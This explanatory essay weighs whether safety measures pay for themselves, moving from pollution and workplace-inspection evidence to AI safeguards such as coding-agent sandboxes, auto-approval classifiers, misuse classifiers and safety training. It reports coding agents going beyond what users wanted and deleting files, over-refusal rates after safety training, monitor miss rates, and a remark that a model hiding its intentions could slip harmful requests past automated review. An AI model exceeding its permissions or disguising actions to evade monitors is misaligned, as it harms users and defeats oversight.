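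Pollution rules can still be worth their cost to society. The IZA World of Labor review cites an official American assessment of the 1990 changes to the Clean Air Act, which predicted that by 2020 the changes would cost $65 billion a year and bring benefits of about $2 trillion a year. Most of the predicted benefit came from removing fine particles from the air, which was expected to prevent 230,000 early deaths a year. Other rules have cost more than they were worth. But the most successful ones were justified by their benefits to people outside the regulated companies, so regulators did not need to promise those companies a profit.

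### Workplace inspections and who pays for an injury

If any safety rules save companies money, workplace safety rules are likely to be among them. Employers bear a larger share of the cost of a workplace injury than factories bear of the cost of illness caused by their smoke. American employers pay for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injured workers' medical care and part of their lost wages. They also lose production and may have to train a replacement.

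The effect of safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after a serious accident, and injuries usually fall afterward whether anyone inspects or not. But between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency also chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had not been chosen. It counted injuries from insurance claims rather than company logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which alone can make injuries seem to rise.

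After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement appeared to last at least five years. The researchers found no evidence that inspections harmed the companies. About 4.4% of the inspected companies had gone out of business by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study could not rule out a loss that a company would notice, such as 5% of its sales.

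In testimony to Congress, Levine estimated that an inspection saves a company about $33,000 in workers' compensation costs over five years. This is 26% of what the companies in the study spent on average, which was $25,253 a year. In a survey by the insurer Liberty Mutual, most executives thought that each dollar of direct injury costs brought another $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production. Including these raises the estimated saving to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection.

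Most of that total rests on the executives' guesses. It also assumes that all injury costs fell by 26%. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the same calculation gives about $36,000 to $71,000. Some of the saving goes to insurers and reaches the employer only if premiums fall. Most importantly, the study did not measure what companies spent to fix the hazards that inspectors found. The results suggest that many companies recovered a good part of that spending, but they don't establish that companies saved more than they spent.

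It is slightly too generous to call this study a randomised trial, as people often do. The agency chose the companies to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. For these reasons, a review by the US Department of Labor rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate". However, the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, and the study is still much better than most research on safety rules.

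Levine suggests that an inspection could reduce injuries by making a company fix a violation, giving managers information they lacked, or making them focus more on safety. If injuries fell mainly because of the new information or focus, these companies had been overlooking savings in the way Porter described. If the companies acted mainly to avoid a fine, the changes may have cost them more than they saved. The study cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by giving some workplaces the inspector's advice without any threat of a penalty.

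The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also runs the Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. Levine points out that companies have to be below average to join and to stay in, so these low rates are not evidence of a bigger success than the 9.4% fall.

Tracking members' injury rates over time doesn't solve the problem. Levine imagines that 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods in the hope of joining, and that the methods do nothing. After two years, some will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will have lower injury rates than before, and lower rates than their industry, even though the programme prevented no injuries. The same would happen if AI companies could join a safety scheme only after a year without serious incidents.

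Stories of voluntary savings have a similar weakness. Ambec and colleagues describe Enviroclub, a Canadian programme that gave small companies workshops and 90 hours of a consultant's time to help them prevent pollution. All of the first 187 projects were profitable, but the companies had volunteered, and the programme asked each one to carry out a profitable project. The result is still useful because it shows that outside experts could find many such projects, which the owners of small companies may not have time to look for. But we can't infer from it how often an ordinary company would find one, or whether a project that improves safety will usually be profitable.

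Companies have less to gain from safety when injured customers have no practical way to claim compensation. Carmakers in the 1950s seldom paid when a driver died in a crash, so a seat belt could earn them money only if buyers wanted it. Ford advertised safety heavily for its 1956 cars and offered lap belts as an option. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. The sales figures were poor evidence for this, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before. In 1959 Volvo began to fit the three-point belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it let other carmakers use the patent, so much of the benefit went to people who never bought a Volvo. American law began to require belts in new cars in 1968, whether or not carmakers found them profitable.

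### Nuclear plants and the cost of downtime

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profits, so critics feared they would neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold reactors with those that utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Unsafe events are rare, so the estimates are uncertain, but Hausman found no evidence that safety had worsened. The sold plants also produced more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram) found that the sales and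 accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% increase in operating efficiency.

In a summary of the research, Hausman suggests that the same change in incentives produced both results. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it makes a large profit each day it operates. If a plant earns $1 million a day above its running costs, a fault that closes it for a month costs the owner $30 million, plus repairs. An owner who keeps the profit has a strong reason to prevent that fault. A utility whose prices were based on its costs had less reason to, because it gained less from extra output and lost less from a shutdown.

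Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed the data on unplanned shutdowns, correcting what they saw as errors in the method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in the same journal. An improvement that depends on two years of data is doubtful, so it is safer to conclude that profit-seeking owners did about as well as the utilities on ordinary malfunctions while producing more electricity.

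Hausman acknowledges that even this conclusion has limits. The most important risk is a catastrophe, which is too rare to measure, so Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disastrous one. The law limits what an owner would have to pay after a catastrophe, so the owner's own losses are not a sufficient reason to prevent it. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, because there is little future profit to protect. An AI start-up about to run out of money would be in much the same position.

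The proposed mechanism also needs a regulator, so the nuclear case is not an example of markets supplying safety on their own. A safety problem is expensive partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order an unsafe plant to shut down. Without that power, an owner might keep running a plant with a worrying fault and collect the $1 million a day. The regulator made unsafe operation unprofitable, which gave owners a reason to find efficient ways to avoid it.

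The Los Angeles refineries that made electricity from waste gas had a similar advantage, because the equipment that cut pollution also helped production. Some AI safeguards work the same way. A check that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files also prevents an interruption to the work the customer is paying for. But when a model gives a fraudster good advice, no one's work is interrupted. A regulator could change that by suspending the service until its provider fixed the problem, but the provider would then be responding to the regulator and not to any natural link between safety and output.

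### Does freedom to choose the method help?

Ambec and colleagues describe an American test of the narrow version, which favours flexible rules. In 1990 the United States replaced its technology requirements for sulphur dioxide at power plants with a market in emission permits. Compliance cost at least 40% less than forecast. Power companies could now switch to coal with less sulphur or blend different fuels. The old rules had required scrubbers to remove up to 90% of the sulphur from a plant's exhaust, and a company gained nothing by removing more. With permits, each extra tonne it removed left it with one more permit to sell or one fewer to buy.

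The new system also changed who made decisions about sulphur dioxide. Engineers and chemists had usually handled it as a technical matter. Once permits had a price, finance executives began to treat them as assets, and they had the authority and the motive to look for cheaper options. Flexibility made the rule much cheaper to follow, but the programme still cost power companies money overall.

Sweden put a charge on nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992. A study of 114 combustion plants found that they cut emissions extensively at little or no cost between 1990 and 1996. Over that period, the plants learned to cut emissions more cheaply, and the technology improved.

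How a company responds to a rule seems to matter as much as the rule itself. The IZA World of Labor review describes a study of Chinese textile, printing and dyeing companies, where stricter water rules lowered productivity by 13% to 14%. The losses were larger at companies that relied on treating their waste after production than at those that changed how they made the product. Porter and van der Linde would expect this pattern, but changing the production process only reduced the loss.

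Flexible rules can also help some companies and hurt others. According to the same review, the European Union's carbon market raised productivity growth at technologically advanced companies and lowered it at less advanced ones. An advanced company is probably better at finding a cheap way to meet a goal, while a less capable one may do better with clear instructions. If AI companies differ as much in their safety expertise, a flexible rule could cost some of them much more than others.

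Recent reviews disagree about how well the evidence supports the narrow version. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis* covers 1,035 publications up to 2025. It finds consistent support for the weak and narrow versions and concludes that the strong version depends on circumstances. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) covers 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022, which usually confirmed the weak version but rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often.

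The two reviews cover different sets of papers. Lah and Kotnik found that researchers had tested the narrow version least and had measured innovation and productivity inconsistently. The individual cases are more informative. They give fairly good reason to think that flexible rules cost less, at least for competent companies, but much less reason to expect a profit.

The sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide schemes also had an advantage that AI regulators often lack. A power plant can measure what leaves its chimney, so the regulator could set a price or a limit per tonne and let the company decide how to cut emissions. A business that uses an AI agent can similarly count mistaken refunds or deleted files, but nobody can yet produce an equally accurate count of the frauds a model has assisted. A rule that rewards companies for reducing a number is effective only to the extent that the number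 tracks the harm.

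## Which safeguards on deployed AI save money, and which have only become cheap?

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on its user's computer, where a bad command can delete files or publish a password. The companies that make these agents first dealt with this danger by having the agent stop and ask for permission. This uses almost no computing power but a lot of labour, because a skilled developer has to read and answer each request while the agent waits. A safeguard that replaces this labour without letting more harm through has a good chance of paying for itself.

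Misuse classifiers have always been an extra expense because they don't replace any labour. Their cost has fallen a great deal, but a company would still save money by switching them off.

### Fewer interruptions

In October 2025 Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a sandbox. Inside it, the operating system lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Commands that stay within those limits can run without the user's approval. The sandbox makes the agent safer because the limits hold even when the user isn't paying attention. It also cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

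The saving in time is probably smaller than 84%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. People who had to approve all 18 spent an average of 142 seconds. When a model approved 8 actions and referred the other 10 to them, people spent 120 seconds. Prompts fell by 44% but time by only 16%, presumably because the model had removed the easy decisions. With a coding agent, though, waiting for approval can take more time than giving it. If a prompt appears just after the developer leaves for lunch, the agent may wait an hour for a decision that takes ten seconds.

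Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that some tasks need access that the sandbox blocks. In 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

Auto mode skips the check for actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. For the rest, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions Claude Code had taken for Anthropic employees. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. Sometimes it asks the user for approval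 instead, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from use inside the company. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model denied 7 of the 720. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of these, leaving 3 for a person to handle. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues estimate that sessions stopped for approval about 200 times less often.

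Companies found this saving without a regulator pointing it out. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who had begun building a similar check before Anthropic released one. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Critics of the Porter hypothesis would expect companies to find such a saving on their own, since a problem that interrupts paying customers all day is hard to overlook.

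### What the automatic check catches

Saving labour would not be worthwhile if more dangerous commands got through, but in one test auto mode blocked more of them than people did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous commands never ran, whatever the testers answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

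Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than auto mode alone, and would still have interrupted developers for every approval. Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

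There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers worked in an environment built for the purpose, so they had no code of their own to lose, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. A clearly dangerous command may also be easier for a classifier to recognise than one whose danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine of them. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of similar cases, but OpenAI had made those up for the test.

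The biggest limitation is that the 13.6% comes from people who mostly clicked through their prompts. Someone who reads each prompt carefully would do better, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for that person. The value of the automatic check therefore depends on how many people are inattentive.

Independent evidence suggests that people give many approvals without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do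 It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, also reports rising approval and declining scrutiny, though approval would also rise if the agents had improved.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, which suggests they pay attention when a decision seems worth the effort.

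Auto mode adds a check for the many developers who otherwise have no human approval step. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with a different model as its classifier and found harm in 14.8% of test tasks, compared with 19.7% when there was no approval step.

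In some settings people catch far more than 13.6%. In Yan's experiment, participants who were asked to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond their instructions. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain language. People helped by a model blocked 53.9%. The model had passed all 7 unrequested actions on to them, so a person approved each one that went ahead. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and approving them wasn't necessarily careless. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 59.6% shows that the value of automatic review depends heavily on the task and the people it is compared with.

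Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is seriously weakened by the fact that users choose their own mode. Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the live systems that a company's customers depend on. If people follow that advice, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review work equally well.

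The evidence on output has the same problem. Anthropic reports that among business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). But these users chose the mode, and people keen on agents may already have been producing more code. The count also doesn't measure the value of the changes or the time colleagues spend reviewing them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on Team plans in August 2026 and planned to do the same for Enterprise customers about a month later. It could get a better estimate by comparing how output changed in the two groups between those dates.

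Even a much smaller gain could be enough for customers. If auto mode saves five minutes a day for a developer who costs $100 an hour, it saves about $8 a day. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the computing the classifier uses. Those subscribers now get the labour saving, while Anthropic pays for the classifier and has to earn the money back through subscriptions and heavier use.

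### How much extra work would cancel the gain?

An agent that needs less supervision will probably do more work, and more work creates more chances for something to go wrong. We can write the total harm as

total harm = dangerous actions attempted × share that gets through × average damage

In the study of paid testers, the share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 86.4% to 11%. If the average damage from each one that gets through stays the same, agents would have to attempt more than about eight times as many dangerous actions for total harm to rise.

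This threshold depends heavily on how good the old check was. The table gives the threshold for four kinds of human review, using auto mode's miss rates of 11% in the tester study and 17% in real cases. The results are rough because the careful reviewer is hypothetical and the other figures come from tests with different kinds of action.

| Previous check | Share of dangerous actions it stopped | Break-even increase if auto mode misses 11% | Break-even increase if auto mode misses 17% |
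|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.1 times | 5.9 times |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| Participants in Yan's experiment | 59.6% | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| A careful reviewer | 90% | 0.9 times | 0.6 times |

A figure below 1 means harm rises even if the agent does no extra work, so it makes sense to keep manual review for the most sensitive jobs. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but goes back to checking each action by hand when working on production systems.

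We don't know how much dangerous attempts have increased. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, which is above the threshold of 7.8, but this measures time between stops, not dangerous attempts. An agent that used to pause nine times in an hour and now works straight through may do little more than before. The 25% rise in code changes is a closer measure of extra work, despite its flaws. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, total harm would still fall by 84%.

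Average damage could also grow, because people give more access to an agent they trust. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. If average damage doubled, the threshold in the tester study would fall from about eight times to about four. Some of this growth would have happened without auto mode, because the models have improved, so only the part that auto mode causes counts against it.

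The calculation also leaves out what people notice between prompts. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. They can't do that while asleep, though, and the engineer at Nuro once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. We also can't learn much about rare disasters from average rates. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

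### The falling cost of misuse classifiers

Anthropic's misuse classifiers are meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version Anthropic described in 2025 added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reports that the version it introduced in 2026 needs roughly 1% extra computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. On a computing bill of $100 million, the old classifiers would add $23.7 million and the new ones about $1 million.

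*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of 3.5% for the new system, but that is a percentage of the old system's overhead. The old overhead was 23.7%, so the new one is about 0.8%, which fits the figure of roughly 1%. The 1% is also for a system protecting Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. For a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the same amount of screening would add about 5%.

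The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. I​ts third column multiplies each relative cost by 23.7%, so those figures are approximate.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Approximate addition to the computing bill | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer (older design) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
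| Two stages, both using language models | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe (2026 system) | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In a more direct comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the fall is about a third. The 2026 system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage design without a probe. For a service with 10 million requests a day, it would refuse about 1,400 more of them daily but cut the computing bill by nearly 6%. Some of these refusals may be correct, because the rate covers everything the system would have refused during a month of running in the background.

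### Why screening in two stages costs so little

In a two-stage system, a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse. If the expensive classifier checked everything, its cost would be 1. The cost of the two-stage system on the same scale is

relative cost = price of first stage ÷ price of second stage + share passed on

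In the version without a probe, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Two-stage screening therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10). At that price, the first stage saves money as long as it passes on less than about two-thirds of traffic.

When the first stage mistakenly flags a harmless request, such as a chemistry student's homework question, the student doesn't get a refusal, and the provider only pays for a second check. Auto mode's quick and slow checks divide the work in the same way. But a dangerous request that the first stage misses may never reach the second, so engineers have to set the first stage to flag almost anything suspicious. This limits how far they can reduce the share of requests they send to the second.

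The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so any large further saving had to come from making that stage cheaper. A probe is cheaper because it adds only a small calculation to internal activity that the model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. A probe on the version with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

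With a probe as the first stage, the first term in the formula is close to zero. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the relative cost fell from 0.43 to about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Part of the saving since the older design came from a newer classifier model and more efficient software, which made the second stage about three times cheaper to run.

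Google has had similar results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every request with a language model as capable as the one being checked could double the cost of the service. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing about 8% of requests to a language model lowered the error rate below what either achieved alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

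The cost per request leaves out the cost of development. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results, so they focused on designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. Before Anthropic could rely on its new system, testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it. A large provider can spread such costs over billions of requests, but for a small one they could easily exceed the cost of running the classifier.

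### Cheaper than what?

A provider that replaces the 2025 classifiers with the 2026 system cuts its total computing bill by about 18%. A provider that had no classifier would pay about 1% more for computing if it added the 2026 system, and it would also lose some business through wrongful refusals.

Auto mode looks less profitable by this test too. It saves labour compared with manual approval, but compared with no approval at all it uses computing power and occasionally gets in the way. Trębacz and colleagues similarly describe Auto-review as giving up some speed for security compared with unrestricted access. Automatic review is profitable for many customers because they want some check on an agent that can delete their files, and the alternative is to pay people to check. With chatbots, by contrast, no provider would hire people to read every conversation before the chatbot could answer,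 even if there were no automatic check.

In the formula for private return, a misuse classifier saves nothing in operating costs, so it has to pay for itself through avoided losses and extra sales. If a provider spends half of its revenue on computing, the 2025 classifiers would have had to bring in or protect about 12% of revenue to break even, while the 2026 system needs only about 0.5%. The newer system is much easier to justify to a finance department, and Cunningham and colleagues say that cost and refusals had limited how practical the earlier one was to deploy. But most of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not the provider's customers, so even at 0.5% of revenue, a provider needs some reason to pay other than savings on computing, such as a legal duty or a large customer that insists on the safeguard.

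## Does training a model to be safer also make it more useful?

Sandboxes and classifiers leave the main model unchanged. Companies can also train the model itself to behave better, and the most influential example of this made the model far more useful too.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of a text, so it often failed to do what users asked. When someone asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments instead of a story. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers and to rank answers written by the model. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then rewarded GPT-3 for answers that the second model scored highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

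In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The computing needed to run a model rises roughly in line with its size, so a customer could get a better answer with about a hundredth of the computing. The extra training for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

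The safety gains were more mixed. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, the model made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

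The model also got worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. They warned that customers might choose less aligned models if those models scored better.

Most large developers now use RLHF or something close to it, which requires a lot of human labour. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of that labour with a model. The researchers wrote a list of about ten principles describing harmless behaviour. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that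 fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human ratings of harm, while people continued to rate helpfulness.

Companies that used RLHF typically collected tens of thousands of human ratings, and needed new ones whenever they changed their policy on harm. With Constitutional AI, they could rewrite a principle instead. The method also reduced evasive answers, which raters had rewarded in Anthropic's earlier assistant. In tests, models trained this way were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, although Bai and colleagues had told the raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Constitutional AI, like automatic review of an agent's actions, saves money only compared with paying people to do the same job.

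Later work relies more on explaining the principles to the model. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in which the model trains on documents discussing its "model spec", the developer's written account of how it should behave. Two models then given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

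Some alignment researchers take RLHF as evidence that the alignment tax can be negative. Researchers developed RLHF largely to make models do what people want, and companies adopted it because customers liked the results. If there are more techniques like it, even companies that care nothing about safety will have to use them to keep up with competitors. These researchers compare alignment to solar power, which used to be an expensive way to be green and is now often the cheapest option.

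Whether safety training appears to make a model more useful depends on the comparison. Suppose an untrained model scores 40 for usefulness, training it to be helpful raises the score to 80, and training it to be both helpful and harmless raises it to 76. The combined training improves on the untrained model by 36 points, but a company could train for helpfulness alone and score 4 points higher. Bai and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness in models trained on human feedback. Constitutional AI produced more harmless models at the same level of helpfulness, which reduces the tradeoff but doesn't show that training for harmlessness makes a model more useful.

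Critics also object to assigning a tax to a whole technique. An agent could, for example, think through the consequences of an action before taking it, checking whether the action will work, whether it will hurt anyone, or both. The first check makes the agent more useful, and once a company has built it, adding the second takes very little extra work. But the second check gives the agent more to consider, and the agent will sometimes decide not to do what the customer wanted. Techniques with two uses therefore make safety easy to add, but a company still has to choose to add it.

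Even if alignment research makes a model more useful, spending the same money another way might improve it more. If alignment research adds 5 points of usefulness and a larger model would have added 8 for the same price, a company interested only in usefulness gives up 3 by choosing alignment. In 2022 this comparison strongly favoured alignment, because RLHF helped OpenAI's customers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. But almost nobody had yet trained large models to follow instructions well, so the first attempt could achieve an unusually large gain, and the next alignment technique may not do as well.

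### What safety training costs reasoning models

Many of the recent measurements come from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The share of harmful answers on a safety test fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. But the model's average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% it had scored before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the downside was lost performance.

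Improving a model's reasoning can also make it less safe. One model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time before its reasoning training and more often afterward. A company that makes its product smarter may therefore create a safety problem and have to pay to fix it.

Part of the damage seems to come from the training examples. Huang and colleagues put the same short passage of reasoning before each refusal, which may have taught the model to think less. When they used examples with longer reasoning, the model kept more of its ability but was much less safe. Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that the examples were also too unlike the model's own writing, so they had the model put them into its own words and trained it on the reworded versions (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

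Another approach limits what the training can change. At each step, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates which change would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. Suppose the best safety change is 3 units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and 1 unit in a direction that makes it worse. The method keeps the 3 units and drops the 1. In Young's terms, the tax rate is 0.1, so about 95% of the possible safety gain is still available.

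The results in the table are only roughly comparable across rows, because the three teams used different ability tests and the last row measures harmful answers on a test that includes attempts to trick the model.

| Model | Safety training | Average ability score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B (Huang and colleagues) | Short refusals | 63.4% → 32.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B (Huang and colleagues) | Refusals with longer reasoning | 63.4% → 56.3% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
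| s1.1-7B (Xie and colleagues) | Short refusals | 57.8% → 18.5% | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B (Xie and colleagues) | Short refusals in the model's own words | 57.8% → 48.7% | 55.1% → 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (Sun and colleagues) | Conflicting changes removed | 65.5% → 64.8% | 46.8% → 1.6% |

The average score in the last row barely fell, but the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. Its other scores stayed level or rose slightly. The drop could be partly chance, since a larger model in the same study improved by about a point on that test, but a company that sells a coding agent would still want to know about it.

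Wrongful refusals, which the ability scores don't measure, were a bigger problem. Before safety training, the model refused 4.7% of a set of harmless requests, many of which look dangerous. The version in the table refused 47.7%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, refusals fell to 22.3%, but the model became slightly less safe. The test requests are much harder to judge than ordinary ones, so few real customers would see refusal rates this high.

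Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, so it gave about 10% more wrong answers. A score for the safety of its written reasoning rose from 38% to 73%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found a simpler way to limit the damage. A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Full training can change all 16 million numbers in a grid of 4,000 by 4,000. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the grid unchanged and learns a correction to it. In its smallest form, the correction is the product of two lists of 4,000 numbers, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. This was enough to make three reasoning models about as safe as full training did, with less computing, while their reasoning stayed close to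 the original.

LoRA probably works here because refusing harmful requests is a simple change and reasoning is a complex ability that can tolerate a small disturbance. It wasn't effective when Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to an ordinary chat model and tried to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. They also didn't test whether users could trick the trained models into giving harmful answers.

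The models in these experiments are open, most are small, and researchers added the safety training at the end. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, whose developers can combine safety with other training from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, adds synthetic text to a model's earliest training data and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique if it is easy to add to their existing process and reduces ability only slightly. So reducing the loss of ability from 30 or 40 points to one or two is useful, even if safety training never improves ability.

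### When a safety score measures ability

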